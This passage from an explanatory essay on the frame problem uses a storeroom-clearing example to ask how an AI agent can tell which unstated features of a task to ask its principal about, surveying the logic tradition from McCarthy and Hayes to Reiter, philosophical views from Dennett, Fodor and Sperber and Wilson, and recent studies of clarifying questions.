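# The Frame Problem and Knowing What to Ask: How an Agent Can Tell Which Unstated Features of a Task Matter

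## Why an agent that can ask must still choose its questions

The frame problem in artificial intelligence and philosophy is how a reasoner can keep track of what matters when something changes, without first working through everything that does not matter. It began in the 1960s as a puzzle about describing actions in logic, and philosophers later widened it into a question about relevance in general.

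The problem bears on a current proposal for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running programs, sending messages or moving objects, as well as answering questions. The proposal is that an agent with a limited job needs to understand that job, not everything that people value, and can ask the person who set it when it is unsure. *Task AGI*, an entry in the online AI safety reference work Arbital, lists this as one reason why a very capable AI that follows bounded orders might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals by itself. The AI that follows orders can question its user before and during the work. The entry adds the condition that the ambiguous situation has to be "successfully identified as ambiguous".

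Every situation has indefinitely many features that nobody has mentioned, and only a few of them are worth asking about. The agent has to pick out those few before the user can help. Defenders of relying on questions hold that an agent with a roughly right model of human preferences will already ask its user what to do. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes this argument. Critics reply that choosing the question takes much of the knowledge that asking is supposed to replace.

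### The storeroom

On Monday a laboratory manager tells an agent, "Clear the storeroom by Friday so the decorators can start." The room contains about sixty cardboard boxes, dust and a running freezer of research samples. One box holds the letters of a colleague who has died. The manager has mentioned none of this. The problem is the same whether the agent is a robot with arms or a program that hires a removal firm.

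The manager is the agent's *principal*, the person or body that the agent acts for and can ask. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* uses the word in much the same way, and lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build on the models, and the end users. The storeroom has only one principal, but other people also have a stake in what happens there. The samples may belong to a researcher on another floor, and the dead colleague may have a family.

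Clearing the room is a *narrow task*, a bounded job given without a full account of what the principal values. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts a system that learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment with one that learns the person's long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. Narrowness is a matter of degree. In *What is narrow value learning?*, a system that learns which food someone likes is narrower than one that learns the person's life goals. Although the job is narrow, the agent will touch whatever happens to be in the room.

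An *unstated feature* is anything about the situation, or about the effects of acting, that the request does not mention. The freezer is one, and so are the facts that it is running, that its contents will thaw if someone unplugs it, that the dust will settle in the corridor, and that the third box from the door weighs slightly less than the fourth. Many of these features exist only because of what the agent plans to do, so nobody could list them by looking round the room. *Human concerns* are the things people care about and would object to seeing harmed, whether or not they have said so. A *clarifying question* is one the agent asks the principal about the task, before or during the work.

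Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, think the manager could not have solved the problem in general by saying more, because nobody can list all the caveats. They give the example of a friend who goes to get you a coffee. The friend will pour a cup or buy one, and will not bring back a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although you ruled out neither. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, add that people's omissions are not random, because they often leave out what seems obvious to them. If so, a manager who has walked past the freezer for years may not mention that it must stay on.

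People also find out what they left unsaid by seeing the result. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI system that writes research reports. They looked at 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after reading the answer. In 176 of them, the final version added something missing from the first, most often a limit on scope (45% of the 176), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). Three researchers are a small sample, and it includes only cases where the first attempt had disappointed, but the pattern is familiar. An incomplete request for a report does little harm because the researcher can ask again, whereas a manager who learns from a thawed freezer that a request was incomplete has no second attempt.

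An agent that checks the manager's request for missing details will not find a reason to ask about the freezer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who was the president?", which has no answer until someone names a year. The manager's request has one or two gaps of this kind, such as whether "by Friday" includes Friday and whether the boxes should go to the basement or the tip. But "clear the storeroom" already covers the freezer, so an agent that wheels it out has followed the instruction exactly.

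### Asking about everything, asking about nothing

Suppose the agent asks about everything. Ten questions about each of sixty boxes (whose is it, does anyone need it, may it get damp, and so on) make 600 questions. At half a minute an answer, they would take five hours of the manager's time, in which many of the boxes could be carried. If the agent also asks which boxes may stand next to each other, there are 1,770 pairs to consider, and there are still questions about the dust, the lift and the door frame. The list has no natural end. M R and colleagues speak of "virtually infinite possible questions" behind a request as small as a picture of a family having breakfast. The agent could reasonably ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

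People also will not answer questions for long. In the same study, 76 participants each described a series of pictures to an AI assistant so that it could reproduce them, and the assistant could ask up to fifteen questions about each picture. The participants could stop whenever they liked and knew that a bonus depended on how well they did. The median number of answers was three. The stakes were low, and a manager who knew that samples were at risk would presumably answer more. But the manager does not know which question concerns the samples until it arrives, and if it is the 412th, the manager may well answer "yes, fine" without reading it.

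Asking too many questions can also hurt the agent's own work. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software-writing agents, reports that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because irrelevant or unusable answers offset what the useful ones add. A test of how well an agent asks questions therefore has to penalize asking too many. Schneier and Raghavan, who want to measure how far an agent's behavior departs from what its user meant, warn that a model could otherwise earn a perfect score by "drowning the user in clarifying questions" without doing the job. The benchmark HiL-Bench already penalizes agents both for asking too much and for failing to raise what they should have, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes.

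Suppose the agent asks about nothing. By Thursday evening the room is empty and swept, which fully satisfies the request, but the freezer stands unplugged in the yard, the samples have thawed, and the letters have been recycled along with some old invoices. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, describes a smaller case of the same mistake, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It recommends that the assistant consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. Yet in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects models that act as agents to fill in missing details themselves, while taking care over side effects in the real world. The agent should therefore settle most details itself and ask about a few.

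Limiting how many questions an agent can ask does not ensure that it asks the ones that matter. An agent allowed three questions could use them all on the tip, the hour on Friday and the size of the bin bags. M R and colleagues have some evidence of how much the choice matters. They took full written descriptions of pictures, hid between one and fifteen details from each, and let an assistant ask a simulated user exactly as many questions as there were hidden details. A small language model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details. After training that rewarded it for the details it recovered, it recovered 78.2% with the same number of questions. Without any questions, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so better guessing does not explain the gain. Longer questions may explain part of it, since the trained model's questions were some 22 to 37 words longer and also drew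 longer answers. The test was also easier than the storeroom task in one respect, because somebody had already thought every hidden detail worth writing down.

### Four steps to a useful question

For the freezer to survive because the agent asked, the agent has to get through four steps.

1. Represent the feature. The agent's picture of the situation has to contain the fact that the freezer is running and that unplugging it will spoil what is inside.
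2. Judge that it may matter. Out of everything in that picture, the agent has to single this out as something that somebody may care about.
3. Decide that a question is worth its cost, compared with guessing, finding out some other way, or leaving the freezer alone.
4. Act on the answer.

The first three determine whether the right question ever gets asked, and most of what follows is about them.

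An agent can fail at the first step even when it sees the freezer. Suppose it lists the size and weight of each object for the removal, and records the freezer as "white metal cabinet, 90 kilograms, needs trolley". The list omits the features that matter, which are that the freezer is running and that its contents will spoil if it stops. The agent cannot ask about these features, or even be unsure about them, because it does not represent them at all.

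Now suppose the agent knows all the relevant physics. It predicts that once it pulls the plug, the tubes in the freezer will warm from minus 80 degrees Celsius towards room temperature, dust will rise, a pale rectangle will appear on the wall where the freezer stood, and the room will be quieter. Physics alone does not determine which of these effects matters. To pick out the tubes, the agent has to know something about human concerns, for instance that people rarely pay to keep things at minus 80 degrees unless they want them to last. The letters are a harder case, because nothing physically remarkable happens to a sheet of paper in a recycling bin. They matter because of who wrote them and because there will be no more.

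An agent that has come this far may still have reasons not to ask. The manager is busy, and the decorators arrive on Friday. A third reason, that anyone who wanted the samples kept would have said so, is unsafe to rely on if people tend to leave out the obvious. The agent may also be able to find out without asking. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks with information missing, points out that an agent can sometimes infer the missing part by exploring, for example by listing what is in a folder. A dated label on the freezer door might be just as informative. The study also concludes that current agents lack robust ways of asking only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. An agent can ask too much as well as too little. If it asks about an empty freezer standing unplugged with its door open, it uses up one of the few answers the manager will give.

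The fourth step can go wrong too. The manager replies "keep it running", and the agent moves the freezer to the corridor and plugs it into a socket that a timer switches off at night.

Something close to the storeroom example has happened in a real laboratory, if the allegations in a lawsuit are right. According to the Associated Press report *College files $1 million lawsuit* (2023), a freezer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was sounding an alarm while under repair, and a notice on its door asked people not to move or unplug it. One evening in September 2020, a cleaner heard the alarm and tried to help by turning on the circuit breakers, but turned them off by mistake. Most of the specimens, the product of more than twenty years of research, were lost. The cleaner had completed the first two steps by noticing the freezer and understanding that something about it needed attention, but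 did not ask the staff what to do. The staff had tried to state the caveat in advance, but the words quoted in the complaint covered moving and unplugging the freezer, not the breakers.

Tests of language models give some idea of where along this path the models stop. Wen and colleagues removed key details from research questions and gave the questions to three AI research agents. They labeled a response "Unaware" if the agent answered as if nothing were missing, "Assume" if it stated an assumption and carried on, and "Ask" if it went back to the user. Unaware was the most common response for all three agents, and an agent that did notice a gap usually made an assumption. In the storeroom example, an Unaware agent has stopped at the first or second step, while an Assume agent has reached the third and decided not to ask. However, the labels relied on what the agents wrote down, so an agent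 that considered a question and silently dropped it would count as Unaware.

Su and Cardie also tested noticing ambiguity separately from asking about it. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly often, in many cases 60 to 80% of the time. When given the questions without that instruction, the models typically answered more than 95% of them, and even the model that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were among the strongest), and most also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of the apparent recognition may just be a bias towards calling questions ambiguous.

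The remedy depends on which step fails. If an agent noticed the freezer but talked itself out of asking about it, telling it to ask more readily could save the samples. If the agent listed the freezer as a white metal cabinet, the same instruction will produce more questions about boxes.

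## The frame problem in logic

Before an agent can ask about the freezer, it has to work out that clearing the room will affect it. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to describe that kind of reasoning precisely. They imagined a program that stores its beliefs as sentences in formal logic, looks for a course of action, and acts once it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. They also wanted the program to consider what another person wants and whether it needs information from someone else.

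### The situation calculus

Their notation is called the *situation calculus*. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the program has only some facts about it. A *fluent* is anything whose value can vary between situations, such as the colour of a box or whether it is raining in a given place. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action a in situation s. For example, if p is standing at a safe in situation s with a key that fits, the safe is open in result(p, open the safe with the key, s). To describe two actions in a row, one puts the first result expression inside the second. Planning then means finding a chain of actions that provably ends in a situation where the goal holds.

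The trouble starts when a plan has more than one step. McCarthy and Hayes considered a plan to telephone somebody by looking up the number and then dialing it. They assumed that the caller had a telephone and a phone book and that the other person was at home, but they still could not prove that the two would talk. The premises did not rule out the caller's telephone vanishing during the lookup. McCarthy and Hayes had to add an assumption, which they admitted was ad hoc, that the telephone and the other person both stay put.

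The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a smaller example, with one rule about painting and one about moving:

- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) holds.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) holds.

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The second rule proves that A is now in the garden. Anybody would add that it is blue, but the program cannot prove this. The first rule makes A blue in the situation straight after the painting. The move produces a new situation, and the only rule about moving concerns position, so it remains possible, as far as the logic goes, that moving A turned it green. Two more rules fill the gap:

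- Colour(x, c) holds after Move(x, p) if it held beforehand.
- Position(x, p) holds after Paint(x, c) if it held beforehand.

Rules like these, which state what an action leaves unchanged, are called *frame axioms*. Only the first is needed here. The second would matter if someone moved A and then painted it.

With M actions and N properties, there are M × N combinations, and nearly every one needs its own frame axiom because most actions leave most properties unchanged. Suppose a program for clearing storerooms covers 100 actions and 500 properties, and each action changes three properties. It needs 300 rules for the effects and 49,700 frame axioms for the non-effects. Adding one more property, such as whether a box is damp, can require up to 100 more rules. The *technical frame problem* is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

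### A default with exceptions that nobody has listed

The obvious remedy is a single rule that a property stays the same unless there is reason to think the action changed it. AI researchers call this the *common sense law of inertia*. Classical logic cannot express it because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Once the program has proved that A is still blue after the move, it must keep that conclusion even when given the new premise that somebody moved A into a pot of red paint. The designer could add exceptions to the rule for a pot of paint, a leaking pipe or a child with a felt pen, but the rule has to work without anyone having thought of these in advance.

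Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic logics*, which allow a system to draw a conclusion because some information is missing and withdraw it if that information is later added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system that answers "no" when asked whether there are direct flights from Detroit to Bologna, because it finds none in its data.

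McCarthy's own version is *circumscription*. It uses a rule that a fact stays true through an event unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that event, which means only that the event stops it from being true. A *model* is a complete way things could be that obeys the rules, and a model is minimal if none of its abnormalities could be removed without breaking a rule. Whatever is true in all the minimal models counts as a conclusion. No rule makes A change colour when someone moves it, so A stays blue.

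McCarthy hoped this would work throughout a small world where someone can move and paint blocks. As Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, it did not, because the theory also had unintended minimal models.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed the failure with a much simpler story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits a while, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. The rules say that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting with a loaded gun kills the person and so is abnormal with respect to being alive, and that a fact persists through an action unless the action is abnormal with respect to that fact. There is no rule about waiting.

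Working forwards gives the story that everyone expects:

1. Nothing forces an abnormality during the loading, so the person is still alive and the gun is loaded.
2. Nothing forces one during the wait either, so the gun stays loaded.
3. The shot kills the person, which is the only abnormality in the story.

But one can also start from the end:

1. Assume that the shot is not abnormal for being alive, so the person survives.
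2. In that case the gun was not loaded when it went off.
3. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This is again the only abnormality.

Both stories have exactly one abnormality, and no story can have fewer, because either the gun becomes unloaded or the shot kills the person. Both models are therefore minimal, and only statements true in both follow in the logic. It follows that the person is alive just before the shot, but afterwards only that the person is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics.

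People prefer the first story because they expect facts to last until something ends them. Yoav Shoham, another researcher at Yale, turned this expectation into a criterion for choosing models, preferring those in which abnormalities come as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott thought this criterion worked for their example but not in general. If several years had passed before the shot, they noted, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that the real reasoning lies in the criterion, and that the logical axiom expressing it adds little. Someone who knows about guns and waiting has to supply the criterion first.

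### Successor state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". The recipe, as York University teaches it, is to gather all the rules about what changes a given fluent and to merge them into one *successor state axiom*. For colour it comes out like this:

- Colour(x, c) holds after action a if and only if a is Paint(x, c), or Colour(x, c) held before and a is not painting x some other colour.

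Lifting, sweeping and moving do not appear in the axiom, so they do not change colour, and the program needs no separate rules for them. The storeroom program now needs 500 axioms, one for each property, instead of 50,000 rules. This also solves the Yale shooting problem. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loads it, or it was loaded before and the action does not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when fired, and the person dies.

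The words "if and only if" rest on the large assumption that whoever wrote the axiom knew everything that can change a thing's colour. A designer who later remembers the pot of paint has to rewrite the axiom. But the program stays within ordinary monotonic logic, and *Reasoning about Action* (2011) reports that a number of researchers think this is enough in many cases.

Interest in defaults also returned. In 1980 Reiter had proposed one under which a fact persists whenever it is consistent to assume that it does. Lifschitz points out that the Yale argument applied to a different default, which minimised abnormality, and not to Reiter's. Researchers later found that rules in the programming language Prolog work much like Reiter's defaults, and software for reasoning with them now has important applications.

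*Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a survey, lists work on the frame problem among the field's major milestones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", although a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, chance, continuous change and indirect effects. Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, adds that successor state axioms settle only how to write the knowledge down, and the program still has to infer what has not changed. Most symbolic AI programs avoid this inference with what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that the action changed and leaving the rest of memory as it was.

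### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup. The spoon moves too, although the description of the action covers only the cup. The *ramification problem* is how to account for such indirect effects. A robot that assumes an action changes only what its description covers will update the position of the cup and go on believing that the spoon is in the cupboard.

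The freezer example works like the spoon example, but a mistake has worse consequences. Unplugging the freezer directly changes only its power supply. The samples spoil indirectly, because a freezer without power stops cooling and the tubes then warm up. If the agent's rules omit any link in that chain, it will use the law of inertia to conclude, falsely, that the samples are still frozen, when it could have been unsure.

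The *qualification problem* concerns what has to be true for an action to work. McCarthy and Hayes encountered it in their telephone example. The page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the entry, the phone system may be down, or the other person may have fallen ill. The designer can add a condition for each of these, but it is always possible to think of another. McCarthy and Hayes suggested an operator meaning "normally", so that dialling normally leads to a conversation unless the program has information to the contrary, but warned that the idea might prove useless. In the storeroom, the agent can wheel the freezer out provided that the lift works, the door is wide enough, nobody has bolted the freezer to the wall, and so on.

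### Why a solved frame problem does not save the samples

McCarthy and Hayes's program has a reason to look for the phone number because it cannot dial without it. If the storeroom is locked, an agent built this way would have the same kind of reason to find out who has the key. But it can prove that the room will be empty by Friday without knowing what is in the freezer, so the proof succeeds and the agent starts work. Such an agent can therefore be led to ask about facts its plan depends on, but not about side effects.

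An agent with effect rules but no frame axioms cannot prove that the samples will be usable on Friday, which could give it a reason to ask about them. But it also cannot prove that the letters will still exist or that the corridor will still be green, and asking about everything it could not prove would take many more than the 600 questions about the boxes. The law of inertia removes all these doubts at once, including the one about the samples. This helps prediction, because nearly all of the doubts were pointless, but it leaves the agent with no reason to ask about the freezer.

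Adding the missing physics only makes the list of abnormalities longer. The warming tubes and the pale rectangle on the wall count equally as abnormalities, because "abnormal" means only that a fact has stopped being true. The logic provides no way to mark which exceptions people would care about.

A designer could add a rule that people object when frozen samples thaw. The designer would then be supplying knowledge of human concerns by hand, and the rule would need its own exceptions (the samples may be duplicates, or their owner may already have thrown them away), which brings back the open-ended list. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus took the frame problem to be about relevance in this wider sense, which the technical solutions do not address.

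### The same mistakes in language models

Language models might be expected to avoid these difficulties, since they do not work from hand-written axioms. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on problems from three benchmarks about small artificial worlds, such as stacks of blocks or crates that trucks carry between depots. Each problem describes the world in English and lists some actions. The model must then work out, for example, what is true at the end or whether an action is possible.

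Wu and Liu found errors in the wrong answers that resemble all three classical problems. Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action did not affect, or failed to change the state of one that it did. Sometimes a model missed an indirect effect. For example, after a block was moved from the top of another block to the table, the model recorded that the moved block had nothing on top of it, but not that the block it had been on was now clear too. Sometimes a model did not notice that an action's preconditions were met, or it invented extra ones and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to inventing preconditions.

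Their remedy was to have the model write out the state of every object after each action, with a separate call for each step. On one set of questions about the depots, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.7% when simply asked to 94.7%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 81.6% to 65.8%. Wu and Liu also corrected the errors they could identify in that test's answer key. The method resembles going through the frame axioms one at a time, and it is practical because these worlds are small enough to write out in full.

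All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes. The mistakes also match the classical problems only loosely, because the logicians wanted a short way to write down what stays the same, whereas the models were losing track of facts they had been given. Wu and Liu accept that their worlds are toys, but argue that a model which fails there is even less likely to succeed in an open-ended setting.

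The tests are also easier than the storeroom because each question specifies which facts to check, whereas nobody will ask the agent on Thursday whether the samples are still cold. The errors affect asking differently, since an agent that invents preconditions may bother the manager about whether it is allowed to use the lift, while one that misses indirect effects will unplug the freezer without asking.

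## The philosophers' reading: how anything judges what is relevant

A program that handles the technical frame problem can predict what clearing the storeroom will do, but it still has to reach the prediction about the samples in time and treat it differently from one about the dust in the corridor. In the 1980s several philosophers argued that this is the deeper frame problem, and that people face it as well as machines. Their version, the *relevance problem*, is how a reasoner can confine itself to what matters without first examining everything that does not.

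### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) gives the best-known statement of the problem and opens with a story about three robots. One of them, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key and pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had a record of where the bomb was but never concluded that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along, so having a fact in memory does not guarantee that a planner will use it. A robot that moves a cup and forgets the spoon inside it makes the same mistake.

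The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of whatever it plans to do. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. Everything R1D1 deduces is true, but an action has endlessly many true consequences, and nothing in the rules of deduction makes it consider the bomb before the walls.

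The designers teach the next robot, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant to the job and to ignore the irrelevant ones. They find it sitting outside the room. When they shout at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it puts each one on a list as soon as it finds that it is irrelevant. Then this bomb goes off too. The labels save R2D1 no work, because it has to derive an implication before it can label it.

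Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why adding rules about relevance does not help. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never remove theorems, so these rules leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add statements that those theorems are irrelevant. Dennett concludes that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without first going through it to decide what to ignore.

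Better knowledge would not have saved R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it has the correct probability of every effect of its plan. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 needs the belief about the bomb, but still has to find it among all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is the problem of induction, which is about what to expect on the evidence, because an agent could have all the right expectations and still not use the right one in time.

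People do manage this somehow. Dennett describes making a turkey sandwich, which depends on many facts he never thinks about, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. He would still have acted differently if someone had told him the turkey was poisoned, and he would be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. He has no account of how people stay alert to such things without checking them one by one. He suspects that they plan somewhat sloppily and make up for it by checking their progress and remembering stories about other people's mistakes, but they still have to remember the right story at the right moment.

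With a very long fuse and a very fast processor, though, R1D1 would eventually prove that the bomb will come out with the battery, and it would have a reason to avoid this because its only job is to look after itself. The story is therefore mostly about how long computation takes. An R2D1 in the storeroom would have a further problem that more speed cannot solve. It labels implications by their relevance to the job, which is to empty the room by Friday. Whether the samples thaw does not affect whether the room is empty, so R2D1 would label "the samples will thaw" irrelevant, and by its own standard the label would be correct. R2D1 would need to know that people care about the samples, and it cannot work this out from the job or from the laws of physics.

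### Fodor and the evidence that could come from anywhere

Fodor thought the problem came from the nature of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared everyday belief revision with testing a theory in science, where anything could turn out to be relevant. Even last night's rain could matter to someone clearing a storeroom, if the boxes are to stand overnight in a yard that floods.

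Some mental processes use only a fixed supply of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to somebody who has just measured them. Fodor thought that much of perception is closed off from other knowledge in this way. Deciding what to believe is not, because no limit set in advance would include everything that might be relevant. A reasoner can therefore never be sure that it has considered enough. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" and regarded it as a fundamental barrier to explaining such thinking as computation.

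Part of Fodor's worry is again about the amount of computation required. A robot with roughly human knowledge cannot go through its whole database every time it moves an arm. But an internet search engine can use an enormous database without reading all of it. In the encyclopedia's example, the engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page, among several billion, that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". Someone has to type in those two words first, however. Similarly, a good index would help an agent that was already considering freezers, but something else would have to prompt it to consider them.

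McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy of updating only what an action changes also saves a great deal of computing, and would have spared R1D1 the proof about the walls. But R1 in effect followed this strategy, and it failed to update the position of the bomb. The encyclopedia's objection is that a robot can safely leave everything else alone only once it has found everything that changed, and the strategy gives it no way to tell when it has. McDermott answered that people make mistakes too. Novice chess players often miss a consequence of a move even though they have all the information they need to work it out.

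Other critics think that Fodor asks too much of a rational being. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) imagine that you are choosing a main course for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso bucco and has complained that you always serve her kedgeree, so you buy veal. You have far more evidence about her tastes, and she may once have said that nobody can find good veal any more. You considered only some of the relevant evidence. If rationality required all the available evidence, they add, it is hard to see why it should stop at your own memory and leave out libraries and other people's memories. Deise (2008) argues similarly that Fodor relies on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and that we should replace it with an achievable one.

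The comparison with science is also disputed. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, objects that Fodor compares individual common sense with what the scientific community has accomplished over millennia, so the supposed gap between human thinking and computer models may be an illusion. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* argues that everyday thinking is like scientific inference, but not precisely in the way Fodor claimed.

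These replies weaken Fodor's conclusion about computation more than they answer his question. The person buying veal considered only a few facts about her grandmother, but something selected facts about food rather than the colour of the grandmother's front door.

One candidate is *bounded rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that real reasoners have limited time and memory and settle for an answer that is good enough. This at least lets Hamlet stop thinking. The philosopher Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, doubts that it does much more. If the right moment for a shortcut depends on the situation, the reasoner has to judge the situation before using the shortcut, and the relevance problem comes back. If the reasoner applies the same shortcut everywhere, it will consider less, but there is no reason to expect it to leave out the things that don't matter.

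The encyclopedia raises the same objection to *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, in general. Human limitations are a good reason to put some boundary around what one considers, but they do not settle where it should be. An agent that looks only at the first ten consequences of unplugging the freezer, in whatever order it happens to derive them, will be quick but may never consider the tubes. A designer could write a heuristic that puts the tubes near the top, and the agent could then apply it quickly, but the designer would first have to judge that thawed tubes are the kind of thing people mind about.

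### Fridgeons

Fodor also argued against the law of inertia itself. The law seems reasonable because most actions leave most things as they were, but Fodor asked which things one is counting. He defined a particle as a *fridgeon* at a given moment if and only if his fridge is on at that moment. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so a trivial act changes an astronomical number of facts.

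This causes no difficulty in logic, as the encyclopedia notes, because a short rule can represent the effect on fridgeons. But the law is hard to justify, because "most things stay the same" is true only if one describes the world with suitable predicates, and the law does not supply them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already made a similar point about induction. He invented the predicate "grue", which applies to green things before some future date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both grue and green, yet nobody expects emeralds to be blue after that date.

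The storeroom has its own fridge, and what changes when an agent unplugs it depends on how the agent describes the world. An agent that records only weights, sizes and colours will find that almost nothing changes, while one that counts fridgeons will find that everything does. An agent needs terms such as "frozen", "usable" and "irreplaceable" to find the few changes that somebody would regret. A faster processor cannot make up for a missing term, so this argument is about knowing what matters.

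### Weighing effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson apply their theory of relevance to both Hamlet and fridgeons. They call a piece of information relevant to a person at a given moment if it has *cognitive effects*, that is, if it lets the person form or revise beliefs. The more *processing effort* it takes, the less relevant it is. In their example, a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "You have won $10, $500, or $1,000", because it implies more and takes no more effort to process. It is also more relevant than the statement that exactly one of two things is true: you have missed the $500 prize, or 49 is not the square root of 2207. That statement leads to the same conclusion, since the root is about 47, but takes a good deal of work to process.

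A mind cannot compare every combination of new and remembered information to see which is most relevant, because this would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson think it starts instead with whatever is easiest to notice or remember. This works because such information tends to be relevant. People pay more attention to moving objects than to still ones, to sudden noises than to constant ones, to faces than to feet, and to their own children than to other people's. Seeing a snake also brings to mind what they know about snakes.

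Several lines of thought compete for attention at any time. To decide when to stop pursuing one, the mind can put more effort into those whose effects are growing and drop those that no longer produce any, without ever calculating a total. Sperber and Wilson accept that this will cut off some thoughts that had great hidden potential. Fridgeons drop out for a similar reason. Nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas refrigerated food will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences.

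Sperber and Wilson agree that they have not solved the frame problem as Fodor defines it, but they suspect that he posed it badly. They quote Hayes's remark that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Their theory is a plausible account of how thinking can take little effort and still find mostly relevant things. But it works for people because evolution and learning have tuned human attention to what tends to matter to humans. An agent with different habits of attention could weigh effect against effort in the same way and still spend its time on irrelevant details, such as the order in which someone stacked the boxes.

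Also, an effect in their sense is a change in belief, and a large change in belief can matter to nobody. An agent may revise sixty beliefs when it learns that the boxes are in date order, but only one when it learns that the writer of some letters has died. That one belief has large effects only if the agent can infer that the family would grieve to lose the letters, and an agent that can infer this already knows something about human concerns.

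Sperber and Wilson treat communication separately, because a speaker raises a definite expectation that the listener's effort will be worthwhile. The same expectation lets a listener learn from what the speaker leaves out. Dennett quotes McCarthy's story about a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Somebody suggests walking upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the questioner has neither mentioned nor ruled out. Once the questioner rules it out, the same person suggests a helicopter. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak. An ordinary listener assumes that the questioner would mention a bridge if there were one, and a leak if it mattered.

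When a puzzle leaves something out, the omission is informative because whoever sets a puzzle tries to include everything that matters. The manager made no such effort, and people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, as M R and colleagues observed. The manager may therefore have left out the freezer because it matters as little as the dust, or because nobody in a laboratory would consider unplugging it. The agent cannot tell which without knowing what laboratory staff care about.

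### Dreyfus's regress

The same fact can matter in one situation and not in another, so an agent has to recognise which situation it is in to judge what is relevant. The encyclopedia's example is a robot taking a teacup out of a cupboard. The relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. Even if a programmer listed which facts are relevant in which context, the robot would still have to identify the context from features of the scene.

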